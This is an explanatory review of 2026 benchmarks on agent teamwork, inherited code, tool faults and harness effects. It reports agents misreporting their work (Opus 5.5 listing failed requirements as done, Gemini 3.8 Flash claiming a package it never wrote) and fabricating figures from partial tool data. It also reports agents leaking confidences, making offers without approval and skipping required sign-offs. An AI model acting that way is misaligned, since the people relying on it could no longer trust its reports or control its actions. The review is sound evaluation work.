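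Each of the 101 assignments in *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) places a coding agent in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues. The agent starts from a short handoff note and has to work out what to build. According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the study, the note averages just over 200 words, the requirements are spread across six colleagues on average, and the typical reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files. The agent has eight hours to complete each assignment.

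Written records can also mislead the agent. Some documents describe plans the company rejected long ago, and others contradict the developers' chats, according to the Russian news report *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны* (Antipov, 2026).

An assignment counts as complete only if every requirement works and nothing that worked before is broken. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the fail-to-pass tests and completed 8 of the 101 assignments (7.9%). Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7 (6.9%). None of the other nine models completed more than one. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages and learned only about 2% of the requirements they held.

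When Opus 5.5 first raised an item from the project board, it went to the colleague responsible 93% of the time, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that colleagues sometimes asked it to wait. In 153 of 450 such cases, it never returned to the question, even though hours of working time remained.

The agent also failed to correctly implement requirements it knew about, which accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement. In 49 runs it stopped before finishing the assignment. Its final reports listed 826 requirements as done, but 255 of those (31%) failed their tests. In one project it declared the work finished while its own notes correctly listed eight unfinished items.

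### Would better communication be enough?

To find out how much of the difficulty came from gathering information, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. Their pass rates on the fail-to-pass tests each rose by about 16 percentage points, to almost 79% for Astra, but neither model completed more assignments.

Astra had been failing about 37% of the tests, and giving it the full requirements removed roughly 43% of those failures, which shows that missing information caused many of them. This is consistent with the traced failures of Opus 5.5, 44% of which did not come from faulty work on a known requirement, although the two figures describe different models.

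Strict grading alone does not fully explain why the completion rate stayed the same. Suppose every assignment consisted of five or six independent parts, and Astra had a 62.9% chance of getting each one right. It would then complete about 8% of assignments, which matches the observed rate. Raising the chance to 79% should have increased the rate to about 27%, or some 28 assignments, but Astra still completed only eight. So the remaining failures are not randomly distributed. Most assignments probably contain at least one part that Astra gets wrong even when it knows exactly what to build, or an existing feature that it breaks while working.

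Poor communication could still cause many failures. If an agent had a 64% chance of learning what each of six colleagues knew, independently of the others, it would learn everything in only about 7% of assignments (0.64⁶). Requirements within one assignment are unlikely to be independent, so the true share is probably higher, but even an agent that wrote perfect code would often be missing something it needed. Poor communication and faulty implementation can each block most assignments, so fixing only one leaves the completion rate about the same. Researchers could test this with the reverse experiment, by supplying correct code for every requirement an agent had discovered and counting how many assignments then passed.

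Even with full requirements, the agent must still write thousands of lines of code, in which later parts build on earlier ones. The remaining 21% of failed tests may reflect parts too hard for Astra, or parts it could do if the code around them were correct. The colleagues are also played by a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and the study does not test whether human colleagues would have answered differently.

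*SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) scores communication and code separately. It turns 246 SWE-bench issues into 250 tasks for teams of four or five agents, each acting for a different person. Only the implementer's agent can edit the code, only the agent responsible for testing can submit it, and the approval must name the files it covers. One score records whether the team followed the required process, and another records whether the repair passes the SWE-bench tests.

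The strongest of three recent teams resolved 35.2% of the issues. Depending on the team, 63% to 81% of the runs that completed the whole process, with review, approval and testing all in order, still delivered a repair that failed. A clean process is weak evidence of correct code. The gap between the 35.2% and the 95% that single agents reach on SWE-bench Verified can't simply be blamed on teamwork, because the two sets of issues differ and the teams' agents saw only a cut-down copy of each project, with a median of four files and 116 lines. A fair test of teamwork would give one agent the same cut-down copy and everyone's notes.

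The teams also reacted differently when the colleague who had to sign off could not read the relevant records. Claude Opus 5.5 teams waited until they ran out of turns, while GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V3.2 teams usually went ahead without the sign-off.

### Easy work among other people

CoworkerBench, by Barres and colleagues, simulates 100 office workdays in which the technical work is easy by design. Most of the difficulty lies in knowing what to tell people, whose approval to seek and when to hold back. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, solved 84.0% of the tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 50.0% in all three.

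In the programming director's task, GPT-6.2 Astra passed all 12 checks on one of its three workdays. On the other two, it offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of these two runs, that was the only failed check. The agent had rebuilt the schedule and told everyone who needed to know. On one of the two failed days, the agent told the advertiser when to tune in, then asked her later that afternoon to tell her supporters that the broadcast was off. The run still failed because she had already read the offer and treated the slot as available.

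This task counts as solved under the best-of-three measure, as do 31 others that the agent solved on some runs but not all. In 16 of these 32 tasks, the agent did something the task prohibited during a failing run.

Averaged over all eleven models, the pass rates fall steadily as the checks depend more on other people:

| What the check asks for | Checks | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work the agent can do alone | 238 | 92.8% |
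| Organisational judgement, apart from discretion and fairness | 254 | 76.3% |
| Discretion and fairness | 74 | 61.3% |

This contrast arises partly because the researchers deliberately chose easy technical work. Still, on tasks with both kinds of check, the strongest agents passed every technical check in 79.0% of their failed runs, so those runs failed only on the other kind.

Agents most often failed at discretion by giving away a secret while refusing to share it. Asked whether a colleague is leaving, for example, an agent might reply that it can't discuss staffing changes before Friday's announcement. This accounted for 20% of the failures on discretion and fairness, and for 29% among the three strongest agents.

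Two findings suggest that many of these failures are misjudgements rather than interaction failures, in which an agent loses track of something during a long day. First, more reasoning cut failures to do something required by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. Second, the models that approved the advertiser runs when they read them without the written checks had often noticed the offer. In 19 of 30 readings, they described it and called it acceptable. Claude Fable 5.2 argued that the slot was the programming director's to schedule. These readers had the whole day in view, so forgetting does not explain their misjudgement. A decisive test would give the agent only the advertiser's email and the contract's rule, and check whether it still made the offer.

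General ability is also a poor predictor of whether a model keeps confidences. Across 15 models, scores on Epoch AI's broad capability index correlated at 0.87 with pass rates on most checks, but at only 0.30 with pass rates on keeping confidences. The second correlation is based on just 36 checks, and human reviewers agreed with the judge less often on these than on the others.

### Professionals in the same seat

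Barres and colleagues also put 54 professionals in the agent's position. Those working alone met 39.6% of the checks and passed 6.2% of their workdays outright. An AI assistant raised the share of checks participants met by about 20 percentage points.

The researchers compared the agents with people using 186 human workdays on 27 tasks. Participants worked with the assistant on 126 of those days. The average agent scored 26 percentage points higher than the participants on technical checks and 21 points higher on organisational checks other than discretion. On discretion and fairness, it scored one point higher (95% confidence interval −11 to 15). GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent, did better than the participants on every kind of check.

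These results are a poor measure of how people perform in their own jobs, because the company was unfamiliar and the simulated clock ran at eight times real speed. Someone who spent two minutes reading a contract used up 16 minutes of the simulated day, while an agent that read it in a single turn used up 30 seconds.

The near-tie on discretion may overstate how discreet the human participants were. A participant who falls behind sends fewer emails, and someone who never writes to the advertiser cannot make her an unauthorised offer. Time pressure would therefore lower human scores on required work, but could raise them on some checks that forbid an action. The comparison still shows that the tasks are not trivial for a newcomer, and that an agent can be far more productive than hurried people without being clearly more discreet.

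### A full day of company duties

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated workdays of nine hours each. The agent has nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. It handles routine duties while running a project across several departments, and only colleagues can complete the parts of that project. New events arrive during the day, so the agent has to reorder its work while keeping up with earlier duties.

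Programs check the business results, the deadlines and whether the agent did anything prohibited. A workday counts as solved only if the agent fulfils every duty and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, while 13 models solved fewer than 20%. These scores are imprecise because there are only 56 workdays. If 69.6% means 39 of 56 days solved, the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 80%.

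The simulated colleagues also have less freedom than those in the other two benchmarks because, according to Barres et al., their lines are written in advance. This should make runs easier to repeat, but scripted colleagues can't improvise a reply to an unexpected question or be talked into something they should refuse.

### Why the best scores range from 8% to 70%

All three benchmarks use all-or-nothing grading, but they apply it to very different work.

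| | SWE-CoWork | CoworkerBench | ORGWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rate of complete success | 7.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | 68.2% on a single run (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 69.6% (Fable 5.2) |
| The agent's own work | thousands of lines of code | emails, schedules and records | routine duties and coordinating a project |
| Colleagues per task | 26 | about 5 | 15 |
| Conditions for a pass | every requirement works and nothing breaks | every check passes, about 6 per task | every duty fulfilled and no prohibited action |

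GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both scored much lower on SWE-CoWork than on CoworkerBench, so differences between the models tested cannot explain the gap. GPT-6 Astra completed 7.9% of SWE-CoWork assignments and solved 50.0% of CoworkerBench tasks, while Opus 5.5 completed 6.9% and solved 47.0%. Task selection does not explain the gap either. The failures of four models, including these two, guided the choice of CoworkerBench tasks, which should have lowered their scores there and made the gap smaller.

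Technical difficulty is the most likely cause. Agents pass nearly all the technical checks in CoworkerBench, whereas in SWE-CoWork the best model fails a fifth of the new tests even when it is given every requirement. The number of colleagues seems to matter less, since ORGWorld has three times as many as CoworkerBench but similar top scores.

Those similar top scores belong to different models, and models tested on both benchmarks did not always score similarly on the two. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.3% on CoworkerBench and 55.4% on ORGWorld, but Fable 5.2 scored 57.3% on CoworkerBench and 69.6% on ORGWorld. Scores also vary with the settings used. Opus 5.5 solved 20.2% of the CoworkerBench tasks at low reasoning effort and 47.0% at the highest. In Devin, Cognition's commercial coding agent, it solved 35.0% at an effort level in between.

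Some of the difference may also come from who built each simulated company. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, note that two experts may build quite different environments for the same task. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's donated records to measure how much such differences change agents' scores. They want benchmark developers to report how they selected their materials and, where possible, to retest agents in an environment someone else built.

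The number of conditions an agent must meet to pass affects both the scores and the spread between models. The three strongest agents in CoworkerBench pass about 90% of individual checks. With five or six checks per task and independent errors, they would solve about 55% of tasks; they actually average 60%. Over a longer list of duties, a small difference in reliability produces a large difference in scores. With 20 independent duties per day, an agent that fulfils each one 98.2% of the time completes about 70% of its days without a failure, while an agent that fulfils each one 92% of the time completes about 19%. A gap like the one between Fable 5.2 and the 13 weakest models in ORGWorld could therefore come from a difference of about six percentage points on each duty.

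## Experiments that give the same task with and without the agent's own history

Several research groups have tried to measure how much an agent's earlier work hinders it. They give the agent the same task twice, starting once from code the project's developers wrote and once from code the agent wrote in earlier steps.

An agent's own code could hurt its later work in two ways. The code may already fail the tests for an earlier request, so the next step starts with that failure. Or it may pass every test but be hard to build on, for instance because it repeats the same rule in five places. Better testing would help with the first problem and better design with the second.

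### Milestones alone and in sequence

SWE-Milestone (Deng et al.) shows the largest gap. The benchmark has seven projects, each with 9 to 23 milestones. Scores fall from over 80% on isolated milestones to at most 38.03% when agents work through the milestones in sequence. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved that top score in the OpenHands harness.

These two figures do not compare the same agent under both conditions. Deng and colleagues tested 12 models on tasks in sequence, but they report results for isolated tasks mainly in charts, for models including the Claude family, GPT 5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The clearest matched pair comes from scikit-learn, the project with the biggest drop, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in isolation and 21.1% in sequence.

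Each milestone's score combines recall on the new tests with precision, which falls when old tests break. The benchmark averages these scores within each project and then across the seven projects. If an agent breaks an old test at the second milestone and never repairs it, the failure appears to lower the agent's score at every later milestone too. Deng and colleagues don't say this outright, but their definitions imply it, and they trace such failures through later milestones as "inherited".

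An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent breaks 30 old tests at the first of ten milestones and nothing afterwards, and fixes all 17 required tests every time. At the first milestone:

recall = 17 / 17 = 1

precision = (17 + 1) / (17 + 30 + 1) = 0.375

score = 2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1) ≈ 0.55

If the 30 failures count at every milestone, the agent averages 0.55 over the whole sequence. If they count only once, it averages 0.95.

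Repeated counting also affects how to read one of the main findings. Agents fixed new tests at a fairly steady rate throughout the sequence, while their precision stalled. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents can still write new features but cannot stop regressions from piling up. However, an agent that broke a few tests at every milestone and never repaired them would show the same stall, even if it was no more careless at the end than at the start. In *EvoClaw*, a summary of the work under an earlier name, Deng and Chen project that the best agent would level off at about 45%. They fit the curve y = a(1 − e^(−bx)), which always levels off, so the fit alone can't show that progress would stop.

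Agents also did worse on the new features themselves, losing at least ten points of recall. An average score above 80% requires an average recall of at least 67%, even with perfect precision, and the highest average recall in sequence was 56.3%. The code may not be the only reason, because an agent working in sequence also stays in one long session, and the harness repeatedly summarises or removes older parts of the conversation.

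### The same request from two starting points

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this second difference by starting a fresh session for every request. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempt the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

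In one sequence, the agent first had to make a library accept its input as text. Its code split the text into lines but dropped the line endings, and failed the hidden tests. The agent then had to make another part of the library accept text. It handled the text correctly when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty line-splitting and failed again.

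Such a comparison is fair only if the tests in a sequence are compatible. Developers sometimes remove or redefine a feature on purpose, and a test of the old behaviour would then fail for everyone. Pan and colleagues therefore replayed the developers' three patches in order. After each patch, they ran the tests for that change and all earlier ones, except tests of behaviour the developers had since redefined. They kept a sequence only if every test passed. This proves that the sequence can be completed correctly, so if an old test fails during an agent's run, the agent's code is the cause.

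The replay doesn't prove that the tests accept every reasonable solution. About 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched function signatures, and some of those tests may fail code only because it doesn't use the developers' names. But agents also did 4.4 points worse on the new request when the inherited code ran but behaved incorrectly.

Over all pairs, agents completed the new request about 46% of the time when starting from the developers' code and 40% when starting from their own, a loss of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later loss. When all earlier tests also had to pass, the success rate was 33.6% from the developers' code and 19.6% from the agents' own, a loss of 14.0 points.

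Part of the larger loss comes from how success is defined. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step, so an earlier feature was missing. To pass, the agent would have to add that feature, although the new request doesn't ask for it and the agent never sees the tests. The 5.6-point loss is the better estimate of how much an agent's history interferes with its assigned work.

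### Failing tests or awkward code?

Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by whether the agent's own starting code passed all the earlier tests.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Everything passes, from developers' code | Everything passes, from own code | Difference on the new request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
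| Passes them, and the new request is not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | −1.1 points |

The last row removes cases in which the agent's earlier work had already completed the next request, which would have inflated the success rate for the agent's own code. It also leaves out 18 cases that the researchers could not check. In the remaining cases, overall success was no longer lower when agents started from their own code. It was 2.7 points higher, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points lower to 6.1 points higher.

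The pairs that began with a failing test account for about 5.1 of the 5.6 points lost on new requests, when each group is weighted by its number of pairs. Most of the loss therefore comes from cases where the agent's earlier work was already wrong.

Comparing only the pairs with clean starting code is fair within that group, because both runs in a pair face the same task, but agents tend to leave clean code behind on easier tasks. Even when starting from the developers' code, they succeeded in 54.3% of the clean group and 23.7% of the other. The result therefore doesn't show how well agents could build on their own code in the harder cases if they got it to pass. It also doesn't show that failing tests cause the whole loss in the other group, because code that fails tests may also be badly organised. Researchers could separate the two causes by repairing the faulty behaviour without changing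 the structure, then running the next request again.

A small loss on the new request is also possible in the clean group, where the confidence interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6 points.

Some code that passes its tests causes trouble later. In a library for reading task schedules, an agent had to make old code work with Python 3. The developers had defined two missing names once for the whole file, but the agent rewrote only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Later code from the project's history used the missing names elsewhere, and the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests on the third request.

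In the 619 clean pairs, agents succeeded only from the developers' code 36 times and only from their own code 53 times. Pan and colleagues measured six properties of the earlier changes, including their size and complexity, and none predicted when a change would hinder the next task. Orlanski and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint. But with only 36 cases where just the developers' code led to success, Pan and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect, and three changes may be too few for poor design to matter.

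### Why inherited failures persist

*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose job included repairing old failures, which agents in SWE-Maintain were not instructed to do. The agent receives an ordinary request, but the environment already contains another agent's attempt at it. The earlier agent had submitted its work as complete although the work failed the hidden tests, and the new agent gets no warning.

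On one set of coding tasks, five models succeeded 51% to 72% of the time when they started from the original project, but only 13% to 34% of the time when they started from the failed attempt. The median failed attempt already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

In 59% to 88% of failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The models passed 73% to 88% of those tests when they began from the original project. Every agent looked at the inherited changes, but none discarded them and started again. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the earlier work, ran the visible tests and submitted it without changing a file, then reported that it had implemented the requested encryption package.

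These are interaction failures in the strict sense, because the agents could usually write the correct code when no faulty version was present. The size of the drop is less informative about ordinary sequences, because Li and colleagues kept only failed attempts. They therefore measured the effect of inheriting a failure, not the average effect of inheriting an agent's work. The code also came from a different agent, and the request was a repeat of the original rather than the next in a series.

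Agents that spot a defect don't always manage to repair it. GPT-6 Sol named the defect and tried to fix it in 11 of 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues sampled, compared with at most 2 of 30 for each of three other models, but it still lost 32 points. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, told agents which stated requirements their code had failed to meet, and only 15.4% of failed stages recovered within two revisions. Those stages were probably harder than average, since the agents had already failed them once.

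### When a failure ends the run

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each. For the isolated score, an agent starts each round from a reference solution to the earlier rounds. For the sequence score, it keeps its own code, the run ends at the first failure, and the remaining rounds get zero credit. The agent has four attempts at the sequence, and a round counts if any attempt passes it. The isolated score was 22 to 40 points higher than the sequence score for 12 of the 13 agents. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 78.9% in isolation and 44.0% in sequence.

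The stopping rule could produce this gap even if an agent's own code did no harm. Suppose an agent can pass 78.9% of rounds from any starting code, and take a nine-round task, which is about the average length. If the agent fails the same rounds on every attempt, retrying doesn't help and its sequence score would be about 37%. If it fails at random, four attempts would raise the score to about 74%. The actual score of 44.0% lies between these values, so the gap does not by itself show that building on its own code hurts the agent.

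Under the same rule, an agent starts a round only if its code has passed all the earlier tests. Any extra failures would have to come from code that is hard to build on, defects the tests missed, or the long session. Shen and colleagues report that agents could solve 57.0% of the rounds they failed in sequence when they started from the reference code. At the first round, where the starting code is the same in both settings, the figure was 15.0%. If the 57.0% covers only rounds that agents attempted, the difference suggests that agents fail more often when they continue from their own work. If it also includes rounds they never reached, the stopping rule would explain much of the difference.

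The conversation can carry over between tasks as well as the code. In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) gave five models 80 requests in 15 chains. The models first handled each request separately, starting from the developers' code, and then worked through each chain in sequence, keeping their own code and the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 53 requests separately and 35 in sequence, while GPT 5.2 Chat completed 45 and 39.

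Another language model classified the 45 failures Sonnet had when handling requests in sequence, and attributed 20 of them to the agent working on an earlier request. In one case, the agent had to fix a bug in how a data-analysis library reads nested data. It saw test results from an earlier request, took them for the current task and implemented the earlier feature again. Sonnet lost 18 requests in sequence, fewer than these 20 failures, so confusion about the task could account for the whole gap. However, the labels come from a single model, and a fresh session might not have prevented all 20.

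### Why the gaps differ so much

The experiments differ in what they carry forward and in how they treat old failures.

| Experiment | Length of sequence | What carries over | Effect of an old failure | Loss in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone | 9 to 23 milestones | code and conversation | appears to lower every later score | from over 80% to at most 38.03% |
| SWE-Maintain, new request | 3 changes | code | does not count | 5.6 points |
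| SWE-Maintain, all tests | 3 changes | code | fails later changes until repaired | 14.0 points |
| EvoCode-Bench | 5 to 15 rounds | code and conversation | ends the run | 22 to 40 points for most agents |
| SWE-STEPS (Shastry and colleagues) | 3 to 11 requests | code and conversation | its tests still apply to later requests | 7.5 to 22.5 points |

SWE-Maintain's 14.0 points is the fairest comparison with SWE-Milestone, because both measures penalise old failures that remain in the code. Sequence length probably explains much of the remaining difference. In SWE-Maintain, the loss on new requests grew from 4.0 points with one inherited change to 7.2 points with two. If it kept growing at that rate, the loss would average about 22 points over 14 milestones, the average length in SWE-Milestone. Two measurements are too few to establish such a trend, but they show how small losses at each step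 could add up to a large one.

SWE-Maintain's changes are also much smaller. The developers' patches have a median of 17 changed lines, while those in SWE-Milestone average 570 lines across 27 files. More than a quarter of the later changes in SWE-Maintain don't depend on the earlier ones, which leaves less opportunity for inherited code to interfere.

The choice of models could widen or narrow the gap. SWE-Maintain used GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which completed about 46% of later requests when they started from the developers' code. SWE-Milestone's isolated scores were over 80%, partly because annotators had refined the instructions using isolated runs. An agent that completes only 46% of requests in isolation has fewer successes to lose, but it leaves more failures for its next step.

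No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Running SWE-Milestone's sequences with a fresh session for each milestone and scoring only the new tests would show how much of its gap comes from the agent's code and how much from the conversation and the scoring.

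## Experiments that change the tools, the feedback or the harness

An agent's own earlier work can hinder it, but so can a tool that returns too little information, a harness that ends the conversation too early, or a computer with too little memory. To measure these effects, researchers keep the model and the tasks fixed and change one other part of the setup.

### Changes the agent does not see

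In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test environment on ServiceNow, an IT-support platform. It has over 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are programs that change other records whenever a record meets some condition. The agent doesn't see these programs, and a tool's reply shows little beyond whether the call worked.

In one example, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment, D and E, to a user who already holds three. Both D and E require exactly the user's clearance level. A company rule forbids giving equipment to anyone whose clearance is lower than the equipment requires.

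1. The agent assigns D, and the tool reports success.
2. The user now holds more than three items, so a workflow lowers the user's clearance by one level.
3. The lower clearance triggers another workflow, which takes away every item that requires a higher level, including D.
4. The agent assigns E and sees another success message, although the user no longer has the clearance for it.

Both assignments were correct given the information the agent had. Some of its 108 tools read records, so it could have checked the user's clearance again, but the first reply gave it no reason to.

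The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, the agent carries out work like this, taking an average of 13 actions per task. In another 50, a model reads the record of a run and has to name the broken rule and the action that broke it. In the other 134, a model has to predict which records a series of actions will change, or work out the actions from the changes.

Gupta and colleagues ran the first 50 tasks once with ordinary tool responses and once with an audit log added. After each action, the log lists the fields that changed, with their old and new values.

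| Model | Reached the goal, ordinary responses | Also broke no rule | Reached the goal, with log | Also broke no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Across all four models, the log raised the number of successes without a violation from 10 to 37 out of 200. Missing feedback therefore caused some of the failures, but even with the log, agents broke a rule in 56% of the runs that reached the goal. Agents generally didn't try to undo violations, and no model identified the tasks that the rules made impossible. Agents also see the log only after they act, so they can't use it to avoid the first cascade. They were told to follow the listed actions in order, which left them little room to avoid one anyway.

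The log helped more when models only had to find the violation. Their accuracy rose from 4–6% to 24–42%, and reached 70–80% on records with a single violation. Predicting the changes was much harder, and the predicted and actual changes overlapped by only about 20% on average. A person new to the system would also struggle to guess that a fourth laptop lowers someone's clearance.

### Tools that fail openly and tools that fail silently

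Other researchers make chosen tool calls go wrong by placing software between the agent and its tools. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and stock trading. Each faulty run had one fault, usually early. A run counted as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline for recovery.

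| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Plausible but wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, probably because retrying can't restore it. The differences for the other faults are within normal variation between runs.

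The wrong value looks harmless in the last column because it changed only what the agent read. An agent can give a customer a wrong balance without changing the database. Agents missed about 41% of these errors, but some may have been impossible to catch. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even when the agent saw evidence against the false value in only one of them.

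*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) graded the agent's final answer instead. Four agents attempted 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, in 2,100 runs with faults. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents gave the correct answer in 39.5% of runs and stated a wrong or unsupported one as fact in 38.3%. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. After a timeout, 60.0% of answers were correct and 14.7% were fabricated. When the system denied permission, only 6.6% were correct, but in 78.1% of runs the agent said that it had no answer.

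These rates don't show how much each fault lowers the success rate, because Kaynar and colleagues give no success rate for fault-free runs and different faults hit different tasks. A further experiment on 27 tasks avoided the second problem by making the same call fail at the same point and varying only its reply. Agents answered correctly in 60.5% of runs when the reply said that the data was unavailable, and in 42.0% when it contained misleading partial data. The misleading data also raised the rate of fabricated answers from 16.0% to 35.2%.

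The model also affects how often an agent fabricates answers. DeepSeek-V4 did so in 5.5% of all faulty runs, compared with 19% to 26% for the other three agents, but partial data was the worst fault for all four.

Warnings in the prompt did little against silent faults. Kraishan told two models to check every tool result, and they noticed no more faults than before. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, which cut fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but on partial data it rose from 38% to 40%. An agent that doesn't know rows are missing has no reason to think it is inventing anything. Adding a supervising model and code that checks the answer's figures against the tools' output lowered the overall rate to 10.8%. The rate on partial data was still 32.1%, because a total computed from half the rows matches the output if the tool returned only that half.

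In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) classified 57,240 discussion threads about tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. To test agents under a realistic mix of faults, they injected faults in the proportions they found. The average score from an AI judge on 25 tasks fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and harness, so the faults mostly led to poor answers rather than crashes.

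This loss is far larger than the one Kraishan measured, most likely because 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, while most of Kraishan's disappeared after one call. People tend to report faults that persist, so the mix is harsher than everyday use. A model with 120 billion parameters did not keep a larger share of its normal score than one with 20 billion, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for the larger model.

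### Too many tools

*EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work on natural hazards and other Earth systems, gave agents the same tasks with catalogues of 6 to 170 tools. With all 170, agents scored 9.8 points lower than with 6 and used 19% more tokens. Scores did not fall steadily as the catalogue grew, so the number of tools can't be the whole explanation. Many of the extra tools did similar analyses with different units or assumptions, and agents could combine results that were not comparable.

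Anthropic tested a harness that let the model search for tools and load only the few it needed, instead of loading every tool description at the start. Loading the descriptions of more than 50 tools had used about 72,000 tokens before any work began. With search, accuracy on Anthropic's own large tool libraries rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The change removed a similar share of each model's errors, 49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5.

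This comparison changes two things at once, since the model has fewer tools to choose from and more room in its context window for the work. Anthropic states in its documentation that models choose tools less accurately once more than 30 to 50 are loaded. Narrowing the choice of tools helped much less on AutomationBench, where agents already search for operations.

### Lost and shortened history

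A long run can produce more text than a model can read at once, so the harness has to drop some of it or stop. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a small Qwen3.6 model 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a context window of only 20,480 tokens. The basic configuration stopped a run when the conversation filled the window. The other shortened old tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the agent kept repeating a failing command.

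The model solved 43 tasks in the basic configuration and 72 in the other. Three other models also improved, from 22 to 53 tasks, 16 to 25, and 32 to 54. With room for 262,144 tokens, which almost no run filled, the Qwen3.6 model solved 102 tasks in the basic configuration and 101 in the other.

Most of the gain probably came from the model being able to continue, since it took about twice as many turns when the harness made room. With ample space, the harness had little old text to discard and its prompts were only about 7% shorter per turn, so the near-tie in that condition doesn't prove that discarding old text is harmless.

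Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured the harm more directly on AppWorld, where an agent can look up any record again. Their harness either replaced old history with a model-written summary or deleted the oldest messages. As the context limit tightened, the success rate fell and more tasks succeeded in only one of two runs. Deleting old messages worked at least as well as summarising them at every limit except the tightest, where agents solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with deletion.

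The researchers then returned to 590 points where a summary had replaced part of the history. They let the agent continue from the same application state with either the full recent messages or the summary. The first action after a summary produced about one extra blocked or failed call for every nine continuations. Agents also repeated earlier lookups more often.

Summaries also made it harder for the model to recognise that a task was finished. The researchers asked the model many times for its next action at the point where a run had ended. Under the tightest limit, it stopped in 66.6% of samples when given the full history, 44.6% when given the summary, and 77.2% when given only the most recent messages. The task and the environment were identical each time, so these are interaction failures in a strict sense, caused by how the harness presented the history.

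### Memory and processing power

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model and harness under six settings, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit. The score was six points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

Tripling the allowance cut failures of the computing environment from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether then cut these failures by only another 1.6 percentage points but raised the score by almost four, because the extra memory let the agent solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before.

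The effect of a memory limit depends on how the model approaches the task. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models first install a large set of data-science packages and run out of memory before writing any code. Others implement the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline amount raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the computing set-ups are known to match.

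### Swapping the harness

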